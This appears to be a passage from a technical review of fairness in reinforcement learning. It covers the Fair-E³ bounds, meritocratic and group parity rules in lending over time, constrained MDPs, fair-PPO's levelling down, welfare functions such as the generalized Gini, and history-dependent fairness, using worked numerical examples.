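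Fair-E³ divides states into known and unknown ones. From an unknown state, it takes a random trajectory of a fixed number of steps, H, choosing uniformly at random among the actions at each step. This is always fair, since it favours no action. A state becomes known once the algorithm has taken enough random trajectories from it to estimate its rewards, its transition probabilities and the Q* of every action.

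In a known state, the algorithm can plan using two simplified MDPs built from its estimates, both of which merge all unknown states into one. In the exploitation MDP, the merged state gives no reward, so the best policy collects as much reward as it can among known states. In the exploration MDP, only the merged state gives reward, so the best policy reaches an unknown state as fast as possible.

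Either policy could break the fairness rule if used unchanged. For example, the quickest way to an unknown state might require favouring very bad actions. Fair-E³ therefore restricts both MDPs by deleting every action whose estimated Q* is too far below that of the best action in the same state. All the optimal actions remain, and any policy that uses only the remaining actions satisfies approximate-action fairness. The algorithm then follows the exploration policy if it is likely enough to reach an unknown state soon, and the exploitation policy otherwise. Jabbari and colleagues prove that at least one of the two is always worth following.

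The guarantee is that, with high probability, Fair-E³ obeys approximate-action fairness throughout and gets close to optimal performance after a number of steps of the order of

n⁵ · T* · k^(1/(1−γ)+5) / (min(α⁴, ε⁴) · ε² · (1 − γ)¹²)

Here ε is the permitted shortfall in performance and T* is the time the optimal policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors. The number of states, n, now appears only as a fifth power.

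The exponential growth is now in 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With two actions, the term k^(1/(1−γ)) is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, at a discount factor of 0.9, and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, at 0.99. This growth comes from the random trajectories. To judge an action by its long-run value, the algorithm has to see what happens when good actions follow it, but in an unknown state it can only choose at random. A particular sequence of H actions comes up with probability 1/k^H, and H increases as the discount factor approaches 1. Jabbari and colleagues also give a lower bound, again using the chain, which shows that no algorithm with approximate-action fairness can avoid exponential growth in 1/(1 − γ).

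Even 2¹⁰ is optimistic. The paper's definition of H requires trajectories of 44 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and 2⁴⁴ is about 18 trillion. The rest of the formula is large too. For 20 states, with α and ε both at 0.1, it comes to about 10²⁹ before multiplying by T*, while tossing coins along the chain takes about a million steps. Jabbari and colleagues did not try to tighten the bound, and it beats coin tossing only when there are many more states. Fair-E³ shows that the number of states need not be the obstacle, but its guarantee is far too weak to justify recommending the algorithm to a lender.

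### Actions, people and merit

The definition compares actions, which represent people only in an MDP set up that way. Jabbari and colleagues ask the reader to interpret each action as a choice affecting individuals, such as which applicants to hire. In the earlier lending MDP, however, the actions were to approve or refuse a single applicant, so the definition compares two decisions about the same person and does not restrict how the lender treats different applicants.

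For example, suppose that two applicants, identical except that one is from group A and the other from group B, arrive on different days, and that approval has a higher Q* than refusal for both. The lender could approve the applicant from B with certainty and toss a coin for the applicant from A. This follows the rule, because approval is at least as likely as refusal in both cases. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether a rule could also require consistent treatment across time without a large loss of performance.

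Even when each action does stand for a group, the rule forbids favouring the worse option but doesn't require favouring the better one. Jabbari and colleagues acknowledge that this permits what they call "conditional discrimination". Suppose a firm hires one person a day for 200 days, and the best applicant comes from group A on half of the days and from group B on the other half. The firm could hire from A on the 100 days when A is better and toss a coin on the other 100. It would hire about 150 people from A and 50 from B without breaking the rule. Jabbari and colleagues therefore regard their rule as a minimum. This makes the lower bound more striking, since even a minimal requirement slows learning so much, but it also makes Fair-E³'s guarantee less impressive.

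People's judgements suggest that never favouring a worse option is too low a minimum for fairness. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 200 Americans whether to divide $50,000 between two loan applicants with different repayment rates by giving everything to the better applicant, splitting it equally, or splitting it in proportion to the repayment rates. The rule allows all three, but participants rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal one in every version of the question. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the better applicant when the repayment rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, though not when they were further apart. A second experiment with 1,800 people, which also stated the applicants' race, again found most support for the proportional split. These results are only indirect evidence about the rule, because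 dividing money is not quite the same as dividing chances.

The rule also measures merit by the institution's reward. If a firm's customers are prejudiced and buy less from staff of one ethnic group, hiring from that group has a lower Q*, and the rule allows the firm to favour everyone else. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) summarises a general form of this objection, raised by the economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe. They argue that when the decision-maker's objective defines merit, fairness among people of equal merit can reinforce existing inequalities and leave them unquestioned.

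When merit is measured by Q*, it also depends on the institution's patience. In the earlier example, the applicant was worth approving at a discount factor of 0.9 but not at 0.5. A patient lender is therefore not allowed to favour refusing this applicant, while an impatient lender is not allowed to favour approving the same applicant.

The rule hardly constrains an institution that knows how its environment works. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) points out that the optimal policy is always fair under this definition, although the exact version requires it to break ties at random. A lender that maximises profit with full knowledge would therefore satisfy the rule, however unequal the results.

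Tampering can also make a learner's measure of merit wrong. For example, a seller might buy fake clicks on a platform that learns which sellers to feature. Zhang and Wang show that a small, almost fixed amount of tampering can make a learner treat sellers unfairly in a constant share of all rounds without changing the rate at which its regret grows. A company that monitors only its reward would not notice the unfairness. This tampering is easiest when two sellers are about equally good, because featuring one far more often then barely lowers the platform's reward.

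### Why fairness at every step

Jabbari and colleagues required fairness in every decision made during learning, although judging only the final policy would have been easier. One reason was that applicants rejected during learning don't benefit from a fairer policy later, and learning may take a long time or never end. They also could not see how to exempt even a small fraction of decisions without allowing discrimination against an equally small group of people. If a lender may be unfair in 1% of its decisions, it can be unfair to everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants.

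Equal chances during learning protect groups that the learner knows little about. Under the merit rule, the lender that underestimated low scorers in group A couldn't have refused them all based on a guess.

The merit rule also forbids giving extra chances to applicants the model is uncertain about. Lee and colleagues argue that people from a minority should not suffer because of a model's uncertainty about them, especially if past exclusion caused it. They suggest approving more applicants where uncertainty is high. A learner that did this would break the merit rule whenever the applicant it knew less about turned out to be no better. Giving applicants equal chances means choosing by lottery, and Lee and colleagues cite research in which people's acceptance of a lottery depended partly on how familiar the method was. Equal chances also don't settle who bears the burden of the experiments.

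### Ways round the lower bound

The proven lower bound means that no algorithm can satisfy the exact rule on every MDP and still learn quickly. Avoiding this limit requires more initial knowledge or a different definition of fairness.

Wen and colleagues compare groups instead of actions, and require that the groups receive equal outcomes on average, such as equal rates of loan offers. Their learner starts with a cautious policy that ignores people's states, for example by approving every applicant with the same probability. After enough applicants, it estimates the transition probabilities and switches to the best policy that meets the group requirement under those estimates. With high probability, the learner is fair throughout, within a small tolerance, and the cautious phase is only polynomially long.

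This works because the cautious policy can strongly favour one action, as long as it does so equally for both groups. On the chain, it could go right 95% of the time. The result also assumes that the cautious policy tries every action in every state reasonably often, and the cautious phase lengthens with the inverse square of the lowest of these frequencies. If the policy chose each action with equal probability on the 20-state chain, it would spend only about one step in 524,288 in the last state, and the number of steps needed would again be exponential.

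Other researchers measure unfairness instead of forbidding it. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024), which deals with options whose condition changes over time, defines an ideal policy that chooses options in proportion to their merit. Fairness regret is the total amount by which the learner's choices depart from that policy. *Meritocratic Fairness via $K$-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026), on choosing teams, gives algorithms whose fairness regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average unfairness per round shrinks towards zero. One of these algorithms does all its exploring first. In a million rounds, that would take around 10,000 rounds, or 1%, ignoring constants, and the people who arrive in that period would bear most of the unfairness. This is the kind of exemption that Jabbari and colleagues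 feared.

A learner can also pursue a fair objective without any restriction on individual steps. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a learner that maximises a measure of how well everyone fares. It plans optimistically, using the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. The merit rule would not allow such optimistic planning.

A fairness rule can instead let uncertainty affect people's chances gradually. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) bases a candidate's claim to a high rank on the probability, given the evidence, that the candidate deserves it. An applicant who is 60% likely to be the better of two would get about 60% of the chances. Under the merit rule, each would get half until the learner was nearly certain which was better. However, this definition is for rankings and does not by itself give a fast algorithm for MDPs.

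Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, keep the requirement of fairness in every round but drop merit. Their rule is that people with similar features must have similar chances. If p(x) is the probability of approving someone with features x, then

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

for every possible pair of people, where L sets how strict the rule is. With L = 5 and features scaled from 0 to 1, two applicants who are 0.02 apart can differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of approval. A learner can check this before it acts, because the rule depends on features it can see and not on rewards it has yet to learn. It therefore doesn't have to wait for certainty about who is better.

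The rule still slows learning. Xue and colleagues prove that, with d ≥ 4 features and one common way of measuring distance, regret over T rounds must grow roughly like T^((d−2)/(d−1)), compared with √T without a fairness rule. With ten features and a million rounds, that is about 215,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants. Someone also has to decide which applicants count as similar. Because this is a bandit result, it does not cover a lender whose decisions change its applicants' later prospects.

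## Equal treatment of groups over time

A lender can treat two groups equally today and still widen the gap between them by next year. When decisions have later effects, a definition of group fairness needs to specify a time scale, because the same policy can be fair over one period and unfair over another.

### When parity lowers a group's credit

Liu and colleagues asked whether parity rules help the group that starts behind. In their simulation, a repaid loan adds 75 points to a credit score and a default takes off 150. For a borrower who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

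75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

This is positive only if ρ is above 2/3. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender's expected profit is ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4, which is positive only if ρ is above 0.8. On average, a loan to someone with ρ between 2/3 and 0.8 therefore helps the borrower but loses the lender money, and a loan to someone with ρ below 2/3 hurts both.

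Suppose that the two groups look like this (the counts are fictional):

| Chance of repaying | People per 100 in A | People per 100 in B | Expected score change per loan | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 80 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 75% | 20 | 0 | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 50% | 60 | 20 | −37.5 | −1.5 |

Without a fairness rule, the lender approves only the people in the top row. Group A's average score rises by 10.5 points (20 × 52.5 / 100).

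Demographic parity makes the lender choose one approval rate for both groups. As the rate rises from 20% to 80%, each extra loan in B earns 0.5. Each extra loan in A loses 0.25 up to a rate of 40% and 1.5 beyond it. If the groups are the same size, the lender stops at 40%, and group A's average rises by 14.25 points, the most that any approval rate can achieve. But if A makes up only a tenth of applicants, the profits from B outweigh the losses from A, and the lender goes to 80%. Group A's average then falls by 0.75 points, because 40 of its 80 loans go to people who are as likely to default as to repay. If 78 people per 100 in B were in the top row instead of 80, the lender would stop at 78% and A's average would not change.

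Equal opportunity does worse here. When A is a tenth of applicants, the lender has to approve about 85% of A to match B's true positive rate, and A's average score falls by about 2.5 points. Equal opportunity does better with other distributions, and Liu and colleagues conclude that neither rule is better in general. They also show that equal opportunity can give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a lender with no fairness rule would, if that group already has the higher true positive rate. In this model, a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score if its break-even point is stricter than the borrower's.

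Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with a population of 18% Black and 82% white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the expected average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect on them as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times as much, neither parity rule lowered the average. Such a lender needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it starts out lending very little, and a rule that makes it lend more is less likely to make it lend too much. For the same reason, parity rules also do better when the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group. The scores were real, but the loans and their effects on the scores were assumed.

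Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would approve 40% of group A whatever it did in group B, and would give up half of its profit from A. But this approach requires a good model of how loans change scores. Their model covers a single round and assumes that a refusal does not change an applicant's score on average.

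### A hundred rounds of lending

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google extended the lending model to many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). They simulated bank loans, college admissions and attention allocation, such as deciding which sites to monitor for incidents. A companion paper added a simulation of epidemic control in a social network. In each simulation, an agent receives some information about its environment and takes an action, and the environment changes in response.

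*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) compares lending by two simulated banks, one that maximised profit and one that did so subject to equal opportunity at every step. Over 100 steps, the equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower threshold for the group that started with worse credit. That group's scores fell as a result, and the credit gap ended up wider than under the other bank, but the group also received many more loans. Whether the rule helped the group depends on whether loans or credit scores better measure how well people are doing, which a simulation can't determine.

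The equal-opportunity bank also failed its own test over the long run. It had equal true positive rates at every step, but unequal rates over the whole simulation. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the total. Here is a fictional version with two years:

| | Group A: approved / would repay | Group B: approved / would repay | Rate in both groups |
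|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 16 / 20 | 64 / 80 | 80% |
| Year 2 | 40 / 80 | 10 / 20 | 50% |
| Both years | 56 / 100 | 74 / 100 | 56% and 74% |

The lender treated the groups equally in each year, but most of A's creditworthy applicants came in the year when the lender approved fewer people. A changing population can easily produce this pattern, and checking each year separately would not reveal it.

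### Parity in each round, in totals and in returns

Requirements of group fairness over time fall into three kinds. Stepwise parity requires some statistic to be equal in every round, as in the simulation above. Cumulative parity requires it to be equal over the whole period. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) uses a cumulative version of equal opportunity, which adds up approvals and creditworthy applicants across all rounds before dividing one by the other. On the two-year table, it would report a gap of 18 points. Return parity limits the difference between the groups' expected returns, counting the benefits to each group instead of the institution's reward:

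|G(A) − G(B)| ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerance.

Suppose that a programme runs for ten rounds and can serve one group per round, with a benefit of 1 each time. It serves group A in the first five rounds and group B in the last five. Stepwise parity fails in every round. Cumulative parity holds, since each group gets 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are

G(A) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 4.10

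G(B) = 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁷ + 0.9⁸ + 0.9⁹ ≈ 2.42

With a tolerance of 1, the programme therefore fails return parity. To make the returns equal, it would have to give B about 69% more than A in each round, which would break cumulative parity (5 for A against about 8.5 for B). With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the gap in returns is only 0.24, so the same schedule passes.

If the groups receive the same amount in every round, their totals and returns must also match. Rates, however, can be equal in every round and still differ overall, as the two-year table shows. A decision rule can also affect the groups differently in ways that the statistic doesn't measure. In the earlier lending example, an 80% approval rate in both groups lowered A's average score by 0.75 points and raised B's by 42.

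### Writing the requirement into the learning problem

The standard way to enforce such a requirement is a constrained MDP, which is an MDP with limits on some quantities in addition to the reward. Write d(s, a) for the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Write r(s, a) for the institution's reward, and b_A(s, a) and b_B(s, a) for the benefits to the two groups. The problem is to choose d to maximise

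Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

|Σ d(s, a) [b_A(s, a) − b_B(s, a)]| ≤ ε

Further equations keep the visits to each state consistent with the visits to the states that lead to it. The objective and constraints are all linear in d, so standard software can solve the problem if the MDP is known and not too large. In each state, the policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to its d.

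When an institution must limit the gap between groups' expected returns, the solution often involves chance. Suppose that one policy gives two groups returns of 10 and 4 and earns the institution 100, while another gives both groups 6 and earns it 80. If the gap can be at most 3, the institution can toss a coin to choose between the policies. The groups' expected returns are then 8 and 5, and the institution earns 90 on average. But if the coin picks the first policy, the groups get 10 and 4, so an institution that wants to limit the actual gap needs a stricter constraint.

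A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't solve the constrained problem at the start. The learner that Wen and colleagues proposed therefore solves it only after a cautious opening phase, and its fairness guarantee covers both phases. More generally, a learner can use only policies that the data have shown to be fair. Suppose a new policy's estimated returns for two groups are 4.0 and 3.7, each with a margin of error of 0.2. The true gap could be as large as 0.7. If the tolerance is 0.5, the learner has to keep using a policy already known to be fair until more data reduce each margin to 0.1. The guarantee therefore depends on starting with a policy known to be fair, and on that policy producing informative data.

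Large problems can rarely be solved exactly, so researchers often modify proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO collects trajectories and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than what the policy usually achieves in that state. It then makes advantageous actions more likely, but limits how far the policy can change in one update. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022) adjusts the advantage to account for fairness. In simulations of lending, incident monitoring and vaccine distribution, its policies achieved higher utility with fewer fairness violations than earlier strategies.

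In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead add a penalty to PPO's training objective. One part of the penalty, weighted by α, grows with the difference in the rewards that the groups have already collected. The other, weighted by β, grows with the difference in the rewards that the algorithm predicts for them. They tested this method, fair-PPO, in a game where agents plant, ripen and eat berries. Some agents prefer red berries and others blue. Half of the agents with each preference can move only every second turn, which represents a sensitive attribute such as a disability. Training and testing each took 1,000 games of 3,000 steps.

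Fair-PPO reduced the difference in rewards between fast and slow agents by up to 50–60% compared with ordinary PPO. But everyone became much poorer:

| Remaining unfairness | Penalty weights | Rewards lost by slow agents | Rewards lost by fast agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | α = 0, β = 0.25 | 53% | 56% |
| 0.26 | α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 50% | 52% |
| 0.29 | α = 1, β = 1 | 47% | 47% |

The penalty can be read as mostly levelling down, although La Malfa and colleagues present the similar losses as a shared sacrifice. They define disparity as a difference in rewards, so cutting everyone's rewards by 55% would reduce it by 55% without improving any slow agent's relative position. The slow agents, whom the penalty was supposed to help, lost about half of their rewards. Larger penalty weights did not reliably increase fairness, so a developer would have to find good settings by trial and error.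 Unlike a constraint, a penalty discourages unfairness without setting an upper limit on it.

The experiment concerns agents competing in a game, which differs from lending to people. However, the same levelling down could happen in lending, because a bank can close a gap in returns by making worse offers to everyone. A constraint on differences therefore needs to be combined with a safeguard against falling benefits, such as a minimum return for each group or one of the social welfare functions discussed in the next section.

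### Groups within groups

Equal averages for large groups can hide differences between their subgroups. Suppose women in group A have a return of 2, men in A have 6, women in B have 6 and men in B have 2, and the four subgroups are the same size. The averages for A, B, women and men are all 4. Comparing these averages one attribute at a time shows no difference, although women in A get a third of what men in A get.

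La Malfa and colleagues tested a limited version of this problem by requiring parity between fast and slow agents within each berry preference. Under their fairest policy, unfairness was 0.15 in one preference group and 0.14 in the other, and rewards fell by 57% for fast agents and 54% for slow agents. Parity within subgroups was achievable in the game, but with about the same large loss of reward.

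Adding a constraint for every subgroup quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, many with too few people to estimate a return reliably. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, cite 2025 work by Eaton, Hussing and colleagues on intersecting groups in reinforcement learning with many constraints, and class it as minimax fairness, which aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. This objective would not count levelling down as an improvement. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that their own measure, which compares the average scores of two groups, does not rule out unfairness to subgroups.

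### The price of fairness over time

The price of fairness is the share of maximum possible earnings that a decision-maker gives up to satisfy a fairness rule. If a lender could earn 100 without the rule and 80 with it, the price is 0.2. Jabbari and Wang calculate the worst-case price over all populations. Their rule limits the difference between the groups' average credit scores after the lender has acted, rather than the difference between their approval rates.

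In a single round, the price can be close to 1, meaning that the lender loses almost all its profit, even when the groups are nearly identical. For example, suppose 1% of group A are good borrowers and nobody else in either group is worth lending to. Each loan to that 1% is expected to raise A's average score, and the lender has no sensible way to raise B's. If the rule forbids any increase in the gap between the two averages, the lender must stop lending.

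Over many rounds, the lender can invest in people. A borrower with a 75% chance of repaying costs it 0.25 per loan. If two loans raise that chance to 90%, the lender can expect to recover the 0.5 it spent on the third loan. Jabbari and Wang's policy lends to everyone whose score a loan is expected to raise, even if the lender initially expects to lose money on them. As scores rise, the groups converge towards the maximum score and almost everyone the lender invested in becomes profitable. Jabbari and Wang prove that, under certain conditions, the price of fairness then becomes very small, while the gap between the groups shrinks.

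The theorem's conditions are demanding because real borrowers don't follow the average, and a default can lower someone's score so much that no further loan is worthwhile. In the basic version of the theorem, Jabbari and Wang avoid this problem by assuming that everyone whose score a loan would raise almost always repays. But a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repayment expects a loss only on people who default more than 20% of the time. With these numbers, the assumption means that the lender expects a profit on everyone whose score a loan would raise, so this version of the theorem doesn't cover lending at an expected loss to improve someone's score.

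Another version of the theorem drops that assumption but updates each person's score only after many loans. With a gain of 75 points, a loss of 150 and 100 rounds, the formula requires more than 5,000 loans per person before each update. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula only gives a number sufficient for the proof. In both versions, the lender never lends to people whose scores a loan would be expected to lower, and the permitted gap has to be wide enough to accommodate their low scores.

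The simulation is more encouraging than the theorems. Jabbari and Wang followed a million simulated people for 100 rounds and compared four policies:

- maximising immediate profit
- investing in everyone whose score a loan was expected to raise
- maximising profit while keeping the expected gap in average scores within 0.01
- forcing the expected gap to zero in every round

The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more in total than any other policy, although the repayment probabilities did not satisfy all the conditions of the theorem. In this model, a lender can therefore avoid much of the conflict between profit and equality just by considering long-term profit. However, only loans change scores in the simulation. Liu and colleagues limited their analysis to one round partly because economic conditions might matter more than lending decisions over longer periods. A recession in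 round 20 could wipe out the gains that the lender had paid for in the first 19 rounds.

### Fairness later, discrimination now

Lenders can use long-run measures to excuse present discrimination. A lender that turns away group B this year can always say it plans to make up for it later, and in the ten-round example its totals would be equal. But the people it refuses may get nothing from that, because group B in round eight may be different people. Some of those refused may also have stopped applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who give up on a lender after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how it treats their peers. If many people in B stop applying for these reasons, a later rise in B's approval rate will benefit only those who stayed.

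Group B may also never receive the promised benefits. If the lender goes bankrupt or replaces its policy after round five, group A will have received 5 and group B nothing. During those five rounds, an auditor can't tell whether the lender is discriminating or carrying out the first half of a fair plan.

Stepwise constraints avoid this problem because anyone can check them in the current round without a forecast. They also protect current applicants. Jabbari and Wang cite a 2023 paper by Deng, Sun and colleagues on reinforcement learning with stepwise fairness constraints, but leave fairness at every step in their own model to future work.

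But stepwise parity also lowered group A's credit scores in the lending example. It prevents a lender from temporarily approving more people from a group that past discrimination has held back. In Jabbari and Wang's simulation, the policy that forced the gap to zero in every round earned less than the investment policy. Exact parity is also hard to achieve in small samples. With three applicants from B in a week, the only possible approval rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

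A compromise is to limit how far behind a group can fall at any time. In the programme that serves A for five rounds and then B, the running totals differ by as much as 5. If the limit is 1, the programme has to alternate between the groups. Each group's total is still 5, and the difference in returns at a discount factor of 0.9 falls from 1.68 to 0.34. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the two kinds of requirement differently, by training a policy with both a short-term and a long-term fairness component.

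A better choice of statistic can also make a stepwise rule less harmful. Instead of equal approval rates among all applicants, a regulator could require equal rates among those whom a loan would be expected to help. In the lending example, these are the 40 people per 100 in A and the 80 per 100 in B with a repayment chance above 2/3. The profit-maximising lender approves half of them in A and all of them in B, so it fails the test before any long-run results are in. It can pass by approving all of them in both groups, which would not push anyone into a loan that is likely to hurt them. However, the rule depends on the lender's estimates. If the lender underestimates the repayment chances of people in A, it will leave some of them out of the comparison, and the test will not count their refusals.

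## Sharing long-run benefits among people

One safeguard against levelling down is to give each person or group a separate return and train the policy to maximise a social welfare function, which combines these returns into one score. The MDP then has a reward for each person or group at every step, instead of a single reward for the institution.

### Four welfare functions

Suppose that one policy gives two people returns of 10 and 2, while another gives both of them 5. Four common welfare functions score these policies as follows:

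| Welfare function | Returns of 10 and 2 | Returns of 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 10 |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 |
| Nash product | 20 | 25 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 4.67 | 5 |

The minimum counts only the worst-off person, and the Nash product multiplies the returns together. The generalized Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights:

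W = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Here v₁ is the lowest return and vₙ the highest. Returns of 10 and 2 score 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 10 = 4.67. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the unequal policy scores 5.2 and is preferred. Nearly equal weights make the function behave like the average, and a weight close to 1 on the lowest return makes it behave like the minimum.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, chose the Gini function because it meets three conditions:

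- Efficiency: if a policy could give someone more without giving anyone else less, it is not yet the best policy.
- Impartiality: people with identical characteristics should get similar treatment, so swapping two people's returns doesn't change the score.
- Equity: moving some return from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

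Suppose two people have returns of 10 and 2. Moving 1 from the better-off person to the other gives 9 and 3, which raises the Gini score from 4.67 to 5. The sum stays at 12, so the sum fails the equity condition. Scoring by the minimum return can fail the efficiency condition, because returns of 5 and 9 score the same as 5 and 5. The efficiency condition also rules out the levelling down seen in the berry game, since cutting everyone's return always lowers the Gini score.

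### Training for the Gini score

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer adapted PPO and two other standard algorithms. In their version of PPO, a neural network estimates each user's expected return from the starting states. The algorithm sorts these estimates and gives the largest weight to the user with the lowest one. It then works out how to change the policy to help each user and combines the changes using the weights. If the worst-off user overtakes someone else during training, the two swap weights.

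They tested the algorithms in three simulations: managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling a traffic light where four roads meet, and dividing bandwidth among 16 computers in a data centre. The adapted algorithms shared rewards more evenly than the standard ones and had higher Gini scores. This lowered the average reward in the otter simulation and, to a limited extent, in the traffic simulation. The recipients were species, roads and computers, so the tests show that the training works but not whether people would accept the results as fair.

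### Learning with a welfare objective

Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with a welfare objective can't rely on some of the usual methods. Suppose one action gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, another gives Ben 1 and Ann 0, and a compromise gives each of them 2/3. To maximise what the worse-off person gets, a policy should always choose the compromise. But a learner that explores by pursuing Ann's and Ben's interests in turn may hardly ever try the compromise, because it is neither person's best option.

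Without the compromise, the best memoryless policy chooses between Ann and Ben at random with equal probability. A single choice of Ann then can't be judged a mistake, so the usual method of counting a learner's bad actions doesn't work. The best policy also depends on where the process starts. If Ann receives 1 before the first choice and the discount factor is 0.9, the policy should choose Ben about 56% of the time to make up for it. A learner that planned again without accounting for the starting point would go back to choosing Ben 50% of the time, leaving Ann's advantage in place.

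Cousins and colleagues therefore judge whole policies. At each step, their learner either takes an exploration action or outputs a policy whose welfare must be within ε of the best possible from the current state. They prove that, with high probability, their algorithm, E⁴, does this using a number of exploration actions that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ). That number depends only logarithmically on the number of people or groups. The result holds even if the welfare function changes at every step.

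E⁴ extends the same E³ algorithm that Jabbari and colleagues adapted. It avoids their exponential lower bound because its exploration actions don't have to be fair. Cousins and colleagues warn that these actions could harm some groups more than others. The guarantee is also loose. With 20 states, two actions, two people, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 500 trillion exploration actions, ignoring constants. The guarantee covers the average, the minimum and every Gini function, but not the geometric mean (which ranks policies the same way as the Nash product), because a tiny change in a return near zero can change the geometric mean a lot.

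### Equal chances and equal results

Suppose a programme can serve either Ann or Ben in each of ten rounds, with a benefit of 1 each time and no discounting. It could toss a coin once and serve the winner in all ten rounds, toss a coin in every round, or alternate between them.

| Method | Possible totals | Minimum of the expected totals | Expected value of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One toss for all ten rounds | 10 and 0 | 5 | 0 |
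| A toss in every round | anything from 10 and 0 to 5 and 5 | 5 | 3.77 |
| Taking turns | 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three methods give Ann and Ben the same expected total, but only taking turns guarantees that they actually receive the same total. With the single toss, one of them always gets nothing.

The last two columns correspond to different objectives. If G is the list of returns, a designer can maximise W(E[G]), the welfare of the expected returns, or E[W(G)], the expected welfare of the actual returns. By Jensen's inequality, E[W(G)] is never higher than W(E[G]) for a concave function such as the minimum or the Gini function. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer maximise W(E[G]), as do Cousins and colleagues, whereas *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses E[W(G)].

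Neither objective is enough on its own. The welfare of expected returns is the same for taking turns as for a single coin toss. If there is only one indivisible benefit, such as a donated kidney, the expected minimum return is zero whether the programme holds a lottery or always chooses Ann, so maximising it doesn't favour the lottery. A lottery is reasonable when people cannot share a benefit, but when the programme can serve them repeatedly, taking turns gives them equal actual returns as well as equal expected returns.

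### Remembering who was served

A policy needs memory to take turns when the state is the same in every round. If it depends only on the state, it must use the same probabilities each time, so it can choose who benefits at random but cannot guarantee that people alternate. Siddique and colleagues prove that a memoryless policy, which may have to be random, can always maximise the welfare of expected returns. The result does not hold for the expected welfare of actual returns, because the best action can then depend on who has already benefited.

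Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, argue more generally that fairness depends on history. In their example, a programme has 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries. It could send 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B, or send each country 10,000 a month for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but the first protects A's people earlier. If the programme scores fairness each month by the smaller of the two running totals, the first plan scores 0, 0, 20,000 and 40,000, which adds up to 60,000, compared with 100,000 for the steady plan.

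A programme can assess fairness at every step, from the final totals only, at regular intervals, or after particular events, such as each million doses. In every case, the final shipment alone doesn't show whether the process was fair, so the usual solution is to add a memory of past allocations to the state. If two people take turns, the memory only has to record who was served last, but running totals need much more memory. Alamdari and colleagues simulated a shop that gives out 100 doughnuts, one at a time, to five customers who are not always at the counter. The totals have about 97 million possible combinations, and a learner can visit only a small fraction of them.

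Their algorithm, FairQCM, therefore learns from imagined histories as well as real ones. After each real step, it calculates what the totals and the fairness score would have been if earlier doughnuts had gone to different people. This needs no new experiment because earlier allocations affect the score but not which customers turn up. FairQCM reached higher fairness scores than the other learners in both the doughnut shop and a lending simulation with four applicants. In the lending simulation, it also met the bank's profit target of 10%.

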